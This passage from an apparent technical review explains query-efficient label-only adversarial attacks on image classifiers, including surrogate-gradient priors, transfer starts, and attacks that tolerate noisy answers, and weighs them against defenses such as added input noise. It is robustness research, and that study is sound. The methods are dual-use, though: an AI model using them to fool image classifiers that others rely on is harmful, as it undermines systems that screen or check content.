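RayS still performs a binary search for every flip that passes the check, which took about ten queries per search in tests by Wang, Zuo and colleagues (*ADBA*, 2024). Their attack compares two candidate flips without measuring the distance for either. The attacker tests both directions at the best distance found so far. If neither changes the label, the attacker moves on. If only one does, that one is better. If both do, the attacker tries a shorter distance and keeps adjusting it until exactly one direction changes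 the label.

The test is most likely to separate the two directions when the test distance is the median of the possible boundary distances. Let a be the probability that the boundary in a given direction lies within the test distance. If the two directions are independent, the test separates them with probability 2a(1 − a), which reaches its maximum of one half at the median, where a = 1/2. The attacker then needs two tests on average, and each test takes two queries, so the average total is four queries.

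ADBA-md, the version that uses the median, averaged 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round on six ImageNet networks, while the version that halves the interval averaged 4.3 to 4.8. These averages include rounds that ended after two queries when neither flip helped, so they don't quite confirm the calculation. ADBA-md needed slightly more rounds, because each brought a smaller improvement, but it still used 6 to 20% fewer queries in total.

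The saving makes ADBA slightly less accurate for measuring robustness. When one direction succeeds at a distance where the other fails, ADBA keeps that distance, even though the boundary in the successful direction may be nearer. ADBA therefore overestimates the distance to the boundary a little more than RayS does.

### A start that costs no queries

RayS and ADBA both start by brightening the whole image, regardless of its content. DPAttack (Liu et al., January 2026) uses the image to find a better starting direction before making any queries.

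The attacker splits the photograph into one brightness channel and two colour channels, divides each channel into small squares, for example 8 by 8 pixels, and applies the discrete cosine transform to each square. For every wave pattern, the attacker calculates how much its strength varies from square to square, then draws random noise that varies by the same amount. The attacker transforms this noise back into pixels and keeps only the signs, which gives a direction made up of +1s and −1s. Photographs vary mostly in the coarse patterns, so neighbouring pixels in the result often share a sign.

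The starting distances on ResNet-50 were much shorter than with other methods:

| Start | Mean ℓ∞ distance | Mean ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| DPAttack's frequency-based direction | 0.078 | 28.9 |
| Uniform noise | 0.315 | 49.7 |
| Photograph from another class | 0.362 | 55.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 49.4 |

A mean ℓ∞ distance of 0.078 is still about five times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, so the starting point alone is not enough for a typical image. The starting direction takes no queries, but finding the boundary along it does, and choosing the best size for the squares takes about 15 more on a standard network.

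Liu and colleagues explain the good start by saying that networks are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in photographs. The match between sensitivity and variation was close for one image transformer, ViT-B-32, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.93 across the three channels. For ResNet-50, the correlations were above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in brightness, to which networks are far more sensitive. The explanation therefore doesn't fully account for the short distances in the table, which come from ResNet-50.

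DPAttack also fits the blocks it flips to the starting pattern. The fixed-size blocks in RayS cut across that pattern, so a single block may contain both right and wrong signs, and flipping it improves some values and spoils others. DPAttack instead treats each run of equal signs as a unit, sorts the runs by sign, and merges them into larger groups for the early rounds. With squares of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, a photograph has about 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 runs, compared with 150,528 separate values.

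The closer start and the search over runs seem to depend on each other. In a test on an image transformer with 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images whether it started from even brightening or from DPAttack's direction. When the attacker started from DPAttack's direction and flipped runs instead of fixed blocks, the success rate rose to 85.5%, so at that budget the closer start helped only when the search kept its pattern intact.

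Liu and colleagues also prove that, on average, flipping runs recovers at least as many of the gradient's signs per query as flipping fixed blocks. The proof assumes the true signs form coherent patches. This assumption fits their own measurements poorly for the largest 2% of gradient entries, where it matters most. The average patch among those entries was about one value long in convolutional networks and two in transformers, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

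### Where a small budget goes

Some of these attacks need thousands of queries because a single round can take more than a hundred. In an ℓ2 attack on a 224-by-224 colour photograph, HopSkipJump's binary search has to narrow an interval to one part in 58 million, which takes 26 halvings. The attack also uses 100 probes in the first round, and this number grows with the square root of the round number. Choosing the step length takes at least one more query.

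Sign-OPT always uses 200 probes. The attacker also has to try several step lengths and measure the boundary distance for each. The count below assumes three step lengths at 12 queries each.

| Queries in one round | HopSkipJump, round 1 | HopSkipJump, round 10 | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the boundary and choosing the step | 27 | 27 | 36 |
| Random probes | 100 | 316 | 200 |
| Total | 127 | 343 | 236 |

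HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate a direction, and that share grows as the attack continues. By this count, 1,000 queries are enough for five rounds and 5,000 for sixteen, excluding those needed to find a starting picture.

With a budget of 100 queries, an attacker using HopSkipJump runs out partway through the first batch of probes, before taking a step. An attacker using Sign-OPT runs out at an even earlier stage, because the standard version begins by comparing 100 random starting directions, and each needs at least one query.

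Settings that use fewer queries would help only a little. With 16 halvings instead of 26 and 50 probes instead of 100, the attacker could complete one round and use the remaining queries to return to the boundary. But the probes would have to be longer to make up for the less precise search, and the estimated direction would be about 89 degrees from the true one.

Attacks that flip signs can still make progress with 100 queries, which allow a little over 20 comparisons at ADBA's measured rate. By then the attacker is working with blocks of about 4,700 values. If the values are listed colour by colour, each block covers 21 full rows of the picture in one colour. The attacker can shape only a very coarse pattern this way, so a good starting direction matters a lot.

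According to Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, earlier studies of attacks under query limits typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries, and theirs was the first on label-only attacks with fewer than 1,000. Their Bayes attack tries perturbations already within the size limit until one changes the label, whereas the other attacks start from a heavily altered picture.

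The attacker chooses each new perturbation with Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best input to an unknown function in as few trials as possible. This method works badly in high dimensions, so Shukla and colleagues describe each perturbation with far fewer numbers, 972 in one ImageNet example, and expand them to the full image. Every failed query returns the same result, so the attacker learns only which perturbations to avoid. If the attacker runs out of queries without success, there is no distance to report, whereas HopSkipJump and the ray attacks always have one.

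### Why a particular wrong label costs more

All the counts so far are for untargeted attacks. Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, progress more slowly. On the same ImageNet network, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance after 5,000 queries was 2.3 for untargeted attacks and 38.8 for targeted ones.

The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks depends strongly on the number of classes. CIFAR-100 pictures are the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but they fall into 100 classes instead of ten. After 5,000 queries against a ResNet, the distance for targeted attacks was about twice that for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 (0.41 against 0.21) and more than ten times on CIFAR-100 (0.92 against 0.08). With more classes, each tends to take up a smaller part of the space around a photograph, and more of the neighbouring labels count as failures for a targeted attack.

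*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) describes the regions of individual target classes as narrow and isolated. This is a particular problem for ray attacks, because a ray in a random direction will usually reach some wrong label but may never reach the required one, in which case g(θ) has no value. The attacker therefore has to start from a real photograph of the target class, which is typically much farther from the original than the nearest picture with any wrong label. Chen and colleagues add that an arbitrary starting photograph can lead the attacker to a poor local solution.

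Swaminathan and Akgün designed their Targeted Edge-Informed Attack for this early phase, when the two photographs are still far apart. Suppose the original shows a spoonbill and the attacker wants the label "bee-eater". The attacker starts with a photograph of a bee-eater, marks its edges with a standard filter, and blends in the spoonbill everywhere else. The attacker keeps the edges because networks rely on them to recognise objects. Each blend uses one query and brings the picture closer to the spoonbill, as long as the label remains "bee-eater".

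When blending the whole picture no longer works, the attacker blends small patches where the two photographs still differ most. After 25 failures in a row, the attacker switches to an existing boundary attack for fine adjustments. In the bee-eater example, the first phase reduced the distance by about 20% with 15 queries.

Across 1,000 pairs of photographs and four ImageNet classifiers, the attack needed an average of 251 queries to reduce the distance by 60%, while the next fastest attack needed 845. On ResNet-50, the median distance after 400 queries was 49, compared with 88 for HopSkipJump, which would have completed only two rounds by then, based on the count above.

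These pictures are still very different from ordinary adversarial examples. The starting distance on ResNet-50 was probably above 90, so a 60% reduction leaves a distance of nearly 40, more than ten times the usual ℓ2 budget of 3.0. The method is also designed to preserve the outlines of the target object. At that stage, a person might well see a bee-eater too, and the classifier's answer would hardly be a mistake.

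## Saving queries with a surrogate network's gradients

The attacks in the previous section locate the decision boundary mostly from the target's answers, one bit at a time. An attacker who has a similar network can start with a better guess by computing the gradient on this surrogate, which requires no queries to the target. The attacker then uses the target's answers to correct the gradient. Researchers call a gradient used in this way a prior.

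Networks trained to label the same photographs tend to learn similar boundaries, so a surrogate's gradient usually points at least slightly along the target's. Even a slight match can save many queries because random probing is inefficient. On a 224-by-224 colour photograph, a single random direction has an expected cosine of only about 0.002 with the true gradient. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1, for example, is 84 degrees from the true gradient but about 49 times as well aligned as a random direction. The alignment of a label-only estimate grows with the square root of the number of probes, so matching this surrogate takes about 49², or nearly 2,400, random probes. At the pace of Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, a person would need more than two hours to answer that many queries.

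The same calculation for other surrogates gives the following values:

| Cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's | Random probes needed to match it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 |
| 0.03 | 210 |
| 0.1 | 2,400 |
| 0.3 | 21,000 |

### Early attacks with a prior

An attacker doesn't know in advance how good the surrogate is, and so has to decide how far to trust it. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, worked out the best level of trust for score-based attacks. The ordinary score-based method tries random directions, measures how fast the loss changes along each one, and adds up the directions weighted by these slopes. In P-RGF (prior-guided random gradient-free), the attacker tilts every random direction towards the surrogate's gradient v:

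$$u = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,w$$

Here w is a random direction at right angles to v, and λ runs from 0, which ignores the surrogate, to 1, which uses only the surrogate. The best λ depends on the number of queries, the number of dimensions and the cosine between v and the true gradient. With 50 queries on a 299-by-299 colour photograph, the formula gives λ = 1 once the cosine exceeds about 0.02. The attacker then skips the 50 queries and follows the surrogate's gradient.

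To estimate the cosine, the attacker measures the slope along v and divides it by the length of the true gradient. The length is a single number, so ten random probes estimate it well enough, and the attacker repeats them only every ten steps.

With a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, P-RGF reduced the average number of queries per successful attack from 1,309 to 745 on Inception-v3, from 749 to 331 on VGG-16, and from 673 to 265 on ResNet-50. Success rates hardly changed. The largest saving, 61%, was on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate. With λ fixed at 0.5, the savings were only 5 to 15%, so most of the benefit came from adjusting λ, the level of trust in the surrogate's gradient. Cheng and colleagues also found that this gradient became less useful as an attack went on.

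Unlike P-RGF, which needs the target's scores, the Biased Boundary Attack (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, also 2019) needs only its labels. It changes the Boundary Attack from the previous section by tilting the random sideways moves towards the surrogate's gradient. The attacker fixes the strength of the tilt in advance. Brunner and colleagues suggest 0.3, on a scale where 1 would make the sideways move an ordinary white-box step on the surrogate. Fixing the strength is a weakness when the surrogate is wrong, because the attacker keeps following it just as closely.

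Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) designed SQBA, the attack in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, for budgets of a few hundred queries. The attacker uses the surrogate until it stops helping, then switches to random probes, rather than mixing the two.

In SQBA, the attacker first changes the picture along the signs of the surrogate's gradient, then moves it back towards the original until it sits on the target's boundary. Next, the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient at several points on the line between the original photograph and the surrogate's adversarial example. The gradient is nearly parallel to this line at the original photograph, but almost perpendicular to it a fifth of the way along. Moving along the boundary requires a nearly perpendicular direction, so the attacker takes candidate gradients from beyond that point and chooses the one that brings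 the picture closest to the original while the label stays wrong.

When the useful steps become very short, the attacker switches to HopSkipJump's estimate, starting with about 14 probes instead of 100. Park and colleagues report that, with budgets of 100 and 250 queries, their attack succeeds about five times as often as the attacks they compared it with, including HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and the Biased Boundary Attack.

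### Prior-OPT step by step

Switching between a surrogate and random probes still wastes information, because a mediocre surrogate and a batch of probes would be more informative together. Ma and colleagues combine them in Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT, two extensions of Sign-OPT. Both are ray attacks, so the attacker needs the gradient of the boundary distance g(θ).

The first difficulty is getting this gradient from the surrogate. The attacker finds g by binary search, and a search has no formula to differentiate, even on a network the attacker owns. Ma and colleagues get around this with the surrogate's margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest other score:

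$$h(\theta,\lambda) = \hat f_y - \max_{j\neq y} \hat f_j \quad\text{at the point}\quad x + \lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The margin is zero on the surrogate's boundary. If the ray turns and the point stays on the boundary, the margin must remain zero, so any change caused by turning has to cancel the change caused by moving in or out. Differentiating h(θ, g(θ)) = 0 gives

$$\nabla g(\theta) = -\,\frac{\nabla_\theta h}{\partial h/\partial\lambda}$$

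The denominator is a single number, normally negative because the margin falls as the point crosses the boundary, so the gradient of g points the same way as the gradient of the margin. The attacker can compute the margin's gradient by ordinary backpropagation, but has to evaluate it where the ray crosses the surrogate's own boundary. A binary search on the surrogate finds that point, and neither the search nor the backpropagation uses a query.

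The attacker may own several surrogates, and each supplies one prior. The rest of Prior-OPT goes as follows:

1. Add random directions until there are q directions in total, usually 200. Adjust them so that they are all at right angles to one another, starting with the priors. This removes overlap between surrogates that give similar advice.
2. Test each random direction with one query, as in Sign-OPT, and add the directions up with their signs. This produces a single combined direction.
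3. Measure the actual slope of g along each prior and along the combined direction. Each slope takes a binary search on the target.
4. Multiply each of these directions by its slope and add them up. The attacker turns the ray against the result, using more queries to choose how far.

The slopes in step 3 are the main improvement over earlier label-only attacks. The closest vector to the true gradient that the attacker can build from a given set of directions is the gradient's projection, which weights each direction by its slope. Random directions all have similarly small slopes, so their signs are nearly enough. A prior's slope could be fifty times as large or close to zero, so measuring it gives a good surrogate a large weight and a useless one almost none. If the surrogate points the wrong way, the slope has the opposite sign and the attacker can still use it.

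Let α₁, …, α_s be the cosines between the s priors and the true gradient, after the adjustment in step 1, and let A be the sum of their squares. For the cosine γ between the estimate and the true gradient, Ma and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = A + \frac{1-A}{d-s}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-s-1)+1\right)$$

The first term comes from the surrogates. The second is what the random probes add, and without surrogates it becomes the formula for Sign-OPT.

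For a photograph with d = 150,528, q = 200 and one prior with a cosine of 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.0008. The square root of their sum is 0.104, compared with 0.029 for 200 random probes alone. An attacker without a surrogate would need about 2,560 probes to reach 0.104.

Using priors adds few queries to each estimate, which takes q − s single queries and s + 1 binary searches. At 12 queries per search, the figure assumed in the previous section, the total is 223 queries with one prior and 267 with five. Ma and colleagues say a search typically takes some tens of queries, and at 20 the totals would be 239 and 315. Choosing the step length takes additional queries in every case. At 12 queries per search, one prior adds 23 queries and provides information that would otherwise take more than 2,300. A surrogate with a cosine of only 0.01 is enough to make up for the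 added queries.

Prior-Sign-OPT avoids the searches by testing the prior with one query, as it does each random direction, but this gives the prior the same weight as each of those directions. In the example above, the expected cosine is then 0.036. Even a perfect surrogate would give only 0.07, because its correct direction would be one of 200 with equal weight.

These formulas assume exact slopes and, like the one for Sign-OPT, a target that answers consistently.

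### How much the surrogates help in practice

Ma and colleagues tested the attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The table gives mean ℓ2 distortions for untargeted attacks on ResNet-101 and the transformer Swin. The figures without surrogates are for Sign-OPT, and the rest are for Prior-OPT.

| Surrogates | ResNet-101, 1,000 queries | ResNet-101, 10,000 queries | Swin, 1,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
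|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 4.8 | 86.4 | 9.9 |
| One | 18.4 | 2.2 | 69.4 | 9.6 |
| Five | 15.6 | 1.6 | 37.7 | 2.6 |

The single surrogate in both cases is a ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, and it reduced the distortion against ResNet-101 by about half. Prior-OPT reached a mean distortion of 4.2 after 3,000 queries, while Sign-OPT was at 4.8 after 10,000, so Prior-OPT saved more than two-thirds of the queries. The example with a cosine of 0.1 suggests a far larger saving, but the real cosine may have been lower, and both attacks also use queries to find a starting point and choose step lengths.

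Against Swin, a transformer, the same ResNet-50 surrogate made almost no difference after 10,000 queries. ConViT, a surrogate that is also a transformer, reduced the mean distortion to 5.6. All these networks were trained on ImageNet, so how closely a surrogate resembles its target evidently depends on architecture as well as training data.

Adding surrogates doesn't always help when the query budget is small. On ResNet-101, three surrogates gave a mean distortion of 15.4 after 1,000 queries, slightly better than five did. Each additional surrogate requires another binary search per estimate, and with 1,000 queries the attacker can make only three or four estimates.

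Surrogates can help even when they were trained quite differently from the target. CLIP learned from captioned images collected from the internet, and Ma and colleagues turned it into a classifier by comparing each photograph with the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT brought the distortion below their threshold of 12.3 on 19% of the photographs, while Prior-OPT did so on 51% with one ImageNet-trained surrogate and on 90% with five. Ma and colleagues used only photographs that CLIP and all five surrogates labelled correctly, which may have favoured agreement between the networks.

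The results are less favourable for ℓ∞ distances. After 10,000 queries against Swin, the mean ℓ∞ distortion was 0.128 with Sign-OPT, 0.198 with Prior-OPT using one surrogate, and 0.120 with Prior-OPT using two. All three are at least seven times the usual limit of 4/255.

In a targeted attack, a ray that reaches the required class in the target model may never reach it in the surrogate, which leaves the surrogate's boundary distance undefined. The attacker then computes the prior for whatever label the surrogate gives just beyond the target model's boundary. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, another transformer, Prior-OPT with two surrogates succeeded on 24.7% of images after 5,000 queries, compared with 15.8% for Prior-Sign-OPT and 8.5% for Sign-OPT. After 20,000 queries, the rates were 60.7%, 66.0% and 61.2%, respectively. Ma and colleagues suggest that the binary searches aren't worth the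 queries they use when the priors are poor, which would explain why Prior-Sign-OPT overtook Prior-OPT.

The attacker still needs random probes. When Ma and colleagues attacked the same target using only the two surrogates' gradients, the success rate was 12.7% after both 5,000 and 20,000 queries, because more queries didn't help once neither gradient led to an improvement.

### Starting from a transfer attack

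A surrogate can also supply the starting direction. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate with projected gradient descent, takes the direction of the resulting perturbation, and searches along it for the target's decision boundary. Even if the original perturbation doesn't fool the target, the boundary is often much closer in this direction than in a random one.

Ma and colleagues tested this starting point with three attacks on ResNet-101, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. An attack succeeded if the distortion was below 12.3.

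| Attack | 1,000 queries, usual start | 1,000 queries, transfer start | 10,000 queries, usual start | 10,000 queries, transfer start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Boundary Attack | 47.6% | 89.8% | 86.9% | 97.1% |
| SQBA | 78.7% | 88.5% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Prior-OPT | 42.0% | 94.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |

At 1,000 queries, the starting point matters more than the method. Prior-OPT usually starts from the best of 100 random directions, and from there it does worst of the three methods. It does best when all three use the transfer start. SQBA gains the least from the transfer start, probably because it already begins with the surrogate's gradient. By 10,000 queries, the starting point makes little difference to Prior-OPT.

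With the transfer start, Prior-OPT's mean distortion after 1,000 queries was 4.9, still above the usual budget of 3.0, so many of its successful attacks changed the input more than a standard robustness test would allow.

### Adversarially trained targets need adversarially trained surrogates

The targets so far were standard networks, but Ma and colleagues also attacked networks based on ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training or a related procedure called TRADES. Prior-OPT, using two adversarially trained surrogates, was again the best attack. For ImageNet, these surrogates had the same ResNet-50 architecture as the targets and differed mainly in training details, a closer match than most attackers would have for an unknown target.

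Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested what happens when the surrogate's training doesn't match the target's. They ran nine transfer attacks and two hybrid attacks, which use both surrogates and queries, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. In BASES, the first hybrid, the attacker computes a perturbation against a weighted group of surrogates, tries it on the target, and adjusts the weights according to the response. In TREMBA, the second, the attacker trains a network on the surrogates to turn short lists of numbers into perturbations, then uses the target's scores to search for a list that fools the target.

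For most attacks, Djilani and colleagues used a wide ResNet with 101 layers as the surrogate, in one version with standard training and another with adversarial training. The hybrids used groups of surrogates. The table gives average success rates over the eleven attacks.

| Target | Standard surrogates | Adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 60.1% | 24.9% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 1.8% | 10.7% |
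| ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2 and Swin-L combined | 2.5% | 6.4% |

Switching to adversarially trained surrogates lowered the success rate on the standard target by about 35 percentage points. It raised the rate on the four robust targets by about 6 points, from 1.5% to nearly 8%, which is a fivefold increase.

More computation didn't make up for the wrong surrogate. With standard surrogates, BASES succeeded on 81.1% of images against a standard ResNet-50 but on 2.8% against an adversarially trained one. TREMBA's rates were 89.6% and 3.6%. When Djilani and colleagues gave both attacks four times the budget on the adversarially trained network, BASES stayed below 3% and TREMBA reached 5.2%.

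An attacker may then do better without a surrogate. Square, a score-based attack that changes random square patches of the image, succeeded on 16% of images against the same network within 1,000 queries. It also beat every surrogate-based attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-18, even those using matching surrogates. On Swin-L, BASES with matching surrogates did better than Square (12.6% against 8.7%), but its surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller version of the target trained by the same researchers.

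### Why the training has to match

Djilani and colleagues attribute the results to differences in where standard and robust networks make mistakes. Standard networks share many weak spots, and an attack computed on one of them exploits these. Adversarial training removes the weak spots that such attacks find most easily, so the same perturbation does little to a robust target. An attack computed on a robust surrogate has to exploit weak spots that remain after adversarial training, which another robust network is more likely to share. A standard network may not be vulnerable in the same places, at least not to changes of the same size.

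They tested part of this explanation by computing the gradient of the loss for 1,000 photographs on each surrogate and each target. The gradients of robust targets had higher cosine similarity to the gradients of robust surrogates than to those of standard surrogates, even when the two robust networks differed greatly in architecture and size. According to the formula for Prior-OPT, a higher cosine would save queries for label-only attackers too, but the formula uses the gradient of the boundary distance, and they measured the gradient of the loss.

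The LGV attack gives more direct evidence. The attacker trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects copies of it along the way. When Djilani and colleagues started from the robust surrogate, this extra training destroyed its robustness, and all ten copies they checked had a robust accuracy of zero under a strong white-box attack. GHOST, an attack that makes small random changes to the surrogate's internal connections, left the same network with an average robust accuracy of 51.5%.

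LGV succeeded on 81.3% of images against the standard ResNet-50 but on only 1.6% against Swin-L, much as it would have with a standard surrogate network. GHOST succeeded on 18.0% and 8.2%, respectively. Both attacks started with the same architecture and robust weights, so the loss of robustness is the most likely reason for the difference.

The combined target in the last row of the table, which joins a robust network to a standard one, also fits this explanation. It was the most robust of the tested networks under AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks that includes white-box ones. But attacks with standard surrogates succeeded on it about three times as often as on the robust ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, probably because they could exploit its standard half.

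### Which surrogates to allow

With a small query budget, the choice of surrogate can decide whether a network looks robust. Suppose two attackers target the same network, and each can change an input by up to 3.0 in ℓ2 norm. If the network's decision boundary is flat and its nearest point is 0.2 away, they need a direction whose cosine with the shortest path to the boundary is at least 0.067. The first attacker uses 100 random probes, gets a cosine of about 0.02 and fails. The second has a surrogate that gives a cosine of 0.1, and succeeds without using any queries to estimate a gradient.

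A comparison with people therefore has to state which surrogates the attackers may use, as well as how many queries. An attacker of a standard network can often download a similar network trained on the same photographs. Nobody has a copy that close of a person's visual system, so experimenters use neural networks as surrogates for people. If one attacker uses a ResNet-50 against a ResNet-101 and another uses a neural network against a person, some of the difference in measured robustness will come from how closely each surrogate matches its target.

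One option is to ban surrogates for both targets. Another is to give the network's attacker only surrogates that differ from the target in architecture and training, although it is hard to say how different they should be. A poorly matched surrogate can make a network look much more robust than it is. In *RobustBlack*, the eleven attacks using standard surrogates succeeded on an average of 1.5% of images against the four robust targets, while AutoAttack succeeded on 25 to 51%.

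## Attacks on classifiers that answer with random errors

The attacks described so far rely on consistent answers. People sometimes press the wrong button, and some classifiers also make random errors because their designers add noise to confuse attackers. Attackers can still fool such targets, but they need more queries and a method that tolerates mistakes.

### How one error spoils a binary search

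Suppose an attacker is searching for the decision boundary on the line between the original photograph, at position 0, and a picture that the classifier mislabels, at position 1. The boundary is at 0.3. The attacker tests the midpoint, which the classifier normally mislabels, but a random error produces the correct label. The attacker concludes that the boundary lies between 0.5 and 1. Even if every later answer is accurate, the search converges to 0.5, because the attacker never returns to the half already ruled out.

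An error in the other direction does more harm. If the classifier happens to mislabel the picture at 0.25, the attacker ends up with a picture there that normally gets the correct label. In both cases the picture is far from the boundary. The probes in HopSkipJump's next batch are much too small to cross it, so the attacker can't use the answers to estimate the boundary's direction.

On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, HopSkipJump needs about 15 halvings per search. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, all 15 answers are right only 46% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to 90%, but the attacker has to search again in every round and faces the remaining 10% risk each time.

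*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) measured the damage by replacing a share of a classifier's labels with other labels chosen at random. For each attack, the table gives the median distance it found to the boundary, with the median number of queries in brackets. Distances are ℓ2 distances divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, each query three times | PopSkipJump |
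|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 (12,844) | 0.005 (38,532) | 0.006 (14,270) |
| 5% | 0.022 (13,333) | 0.007 (42,009) | 0.006 (17,856) |
| 10% | 0.036 (13,108) | 0.013 (40,813) | 0.006 (17,931) |

When 5% of labels were randomly replaced, the distance between the original input and HopSkipJump's adversarial example almost quadrupled. Repeating each query three times removed most of that increase, but with 10% of labels replaced, the distance was still more than twice as large as with no errors. The older Boundary Attack's distance grew more than thirtyfold at 5%, with or without repeats.

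### PopSkipJump's two repairs

PopSkipJump is a version of HopSkipJump for targets that make random errors. Its first repair is a binary search that can recover from a wrong answer. The attacker assumes that the probability of getting the correct label falls along the line in an S-shaped curve:

$$p(x) = \nu + (1-2\nu)\,\sigma\big(s(z-x)\big)$$

Here x is the position on the line, z the position of the boundary, s the steepness of the curve, and ν the error rate far from the boundary. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The attacker starts by treating all combinations of z, s and ν on a grid as equally likely, then sends the query whose answer should reveal the most about them. After each answer, the attacker updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. A surprising answer makes some positions less likely without ruling them out, so later answers can correct its effect.

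The second repair adjusts the number of probes to the noise. The search has already given the attacker an estimate of ν. The attacker works out how well HopSkipJump's estimate would align with the true direction if there were no errors, and then how many noisy probes give the same alignment. For n probes around a point on the boundary, in d dimensions, the expected cosine is

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{d-1}{n\alpha^2}}}, \qquad \alpha = (1-2\nu)\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

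This version applies when the error rate is the same everywhere. When n is much smaller than d, it simplifies to (1 − 2ν)·√(2n/(πd)), which is 1 − 2ν times the label-only formula from the theory section.

The extra factor arises because each error makes the attacker add a probe with the wrong sign, which cancels one with the right sign. With 10% errors, 100 probes contain 90 right signs and ten wrong ones, so they contribute as much in the true direction as 80 error-free probes. The random sideways parts of the probes don't shrink, so the cosine falls to 80% of its error-free value. Alignment grows with the square root of the number of probes, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2ν)² times as many to make up for an error rate of ν.

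| Error rate ν | Probes needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

At 50%, the answers are coin tosses and no number of probes is enough.

In the MNIST test, replacing 10% of the labels raised PopSkipJump's queries by only 26%, less than the table suggests. This is probably because a random replacement for a wrong label is usually another wrong label, which makes no difference to an untargeted attack. If the error rates on the two sides of the boundary are a and b, the multiplier becomes 1/(1 − a − b)². With ten classes, a is 10% and b is about 1%, so the formula predicts a 27% increase. The fit is worse with 5% of the labels replaced, where the formula predicts a 12% increase but queries rose by 25%.

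PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes than HopSkipJump, about 1,700 times as long on CIFAR-10 pictures, and this less prominent change may matter as much as the two repairs. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gave HopSkipJump the longer probes, its results with repeated queries improved dramatically, although PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries. They also found that the number of probes per round has little effect on HopSkipJump's results for a given total, so the exact number per round is probably not essential.

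The PopSkipJump paper says that label-only attacks can work on "anything that can be queried often enough; in principle, even humans". Its conclusion is more cautious, because at high noise levels the attack can need orders of magnitude more queries, up to about a million per image in the paper's experiments.

### Noise that a designer adds

To confuse attackers, a designer can add a little random noise to every picture before classifying it. The resulting errors occur mainly near the decision boundary, where attackers send most of their queries. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, this changed the labels of about 2% of clean pictures, but about 25% of the pictures that label-only attacks submitted.

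How much such noise slows an attacker depends on the length of the probes. Suppose the boundary is flat and the attacker's picture lies on it. Let β be the standard deviation of the attacker's change to each pixel value, and σ that of the designer's noise. The label depends on which way the two changes together move the picture across the boundary. The attacker controls only a share β²/(β² + σ²) of the variance of that movement, so the number of probes grows by a factor of

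$$1 + \left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2$$

When the probes are as large as the noise, the attacker needs only twice as many as without noise. But at the start of a typical attack on a photograph, HopSkipJump's standard probes are so small that noise with σ = 0.01 multiplies the number needed by well over 100 million.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result for score-based attacks in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Their upper bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to (σ/β + 0.71)². An attacker can reduce the effect of the noise by using longer probes, but real boundaries curve, so longer probes measure their direction less accurately. On ImageNet, increasing the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rates of two score-based attacks from about 5% to 23% for one and 26% for the other.

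Byun and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, against ResNet-50 networks on 250 ImageNet photographs with an ℓ2 limit of 5.0.

| Success rate of HopSkipJump | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 64.0% | 88.4% | 99.6% |
| Standard network, noise of 0.001 | 13.6% | 20.4% | 32.4% |
| Standard network, noise of 0.01 | 6.4% | 7.6% | 8.4% |
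| Adversarially trained network | 30.4% | 33.2% | 36.0% |

The stronger noise only reduced accuracy on clean photographs from 76.1% to 75.5%, while the adversarially trained network was 57.9% accurate. Judged by the attacks' success rates, a standard network with a little noise is more robust than an adversarially trained one, but this lead may be mostly an effect of the scoring. The rates seem to include photographs that a network mislabelled before the attack began, and the adversarially trained network mislabels many more. In another test, on an adversarially trained network with added noise, leaving out such photographs reduced the success rate from 42.4% to 16.4%. Byun and colleagues also acknowledge that noise this small doesn't stop white-box attacks.

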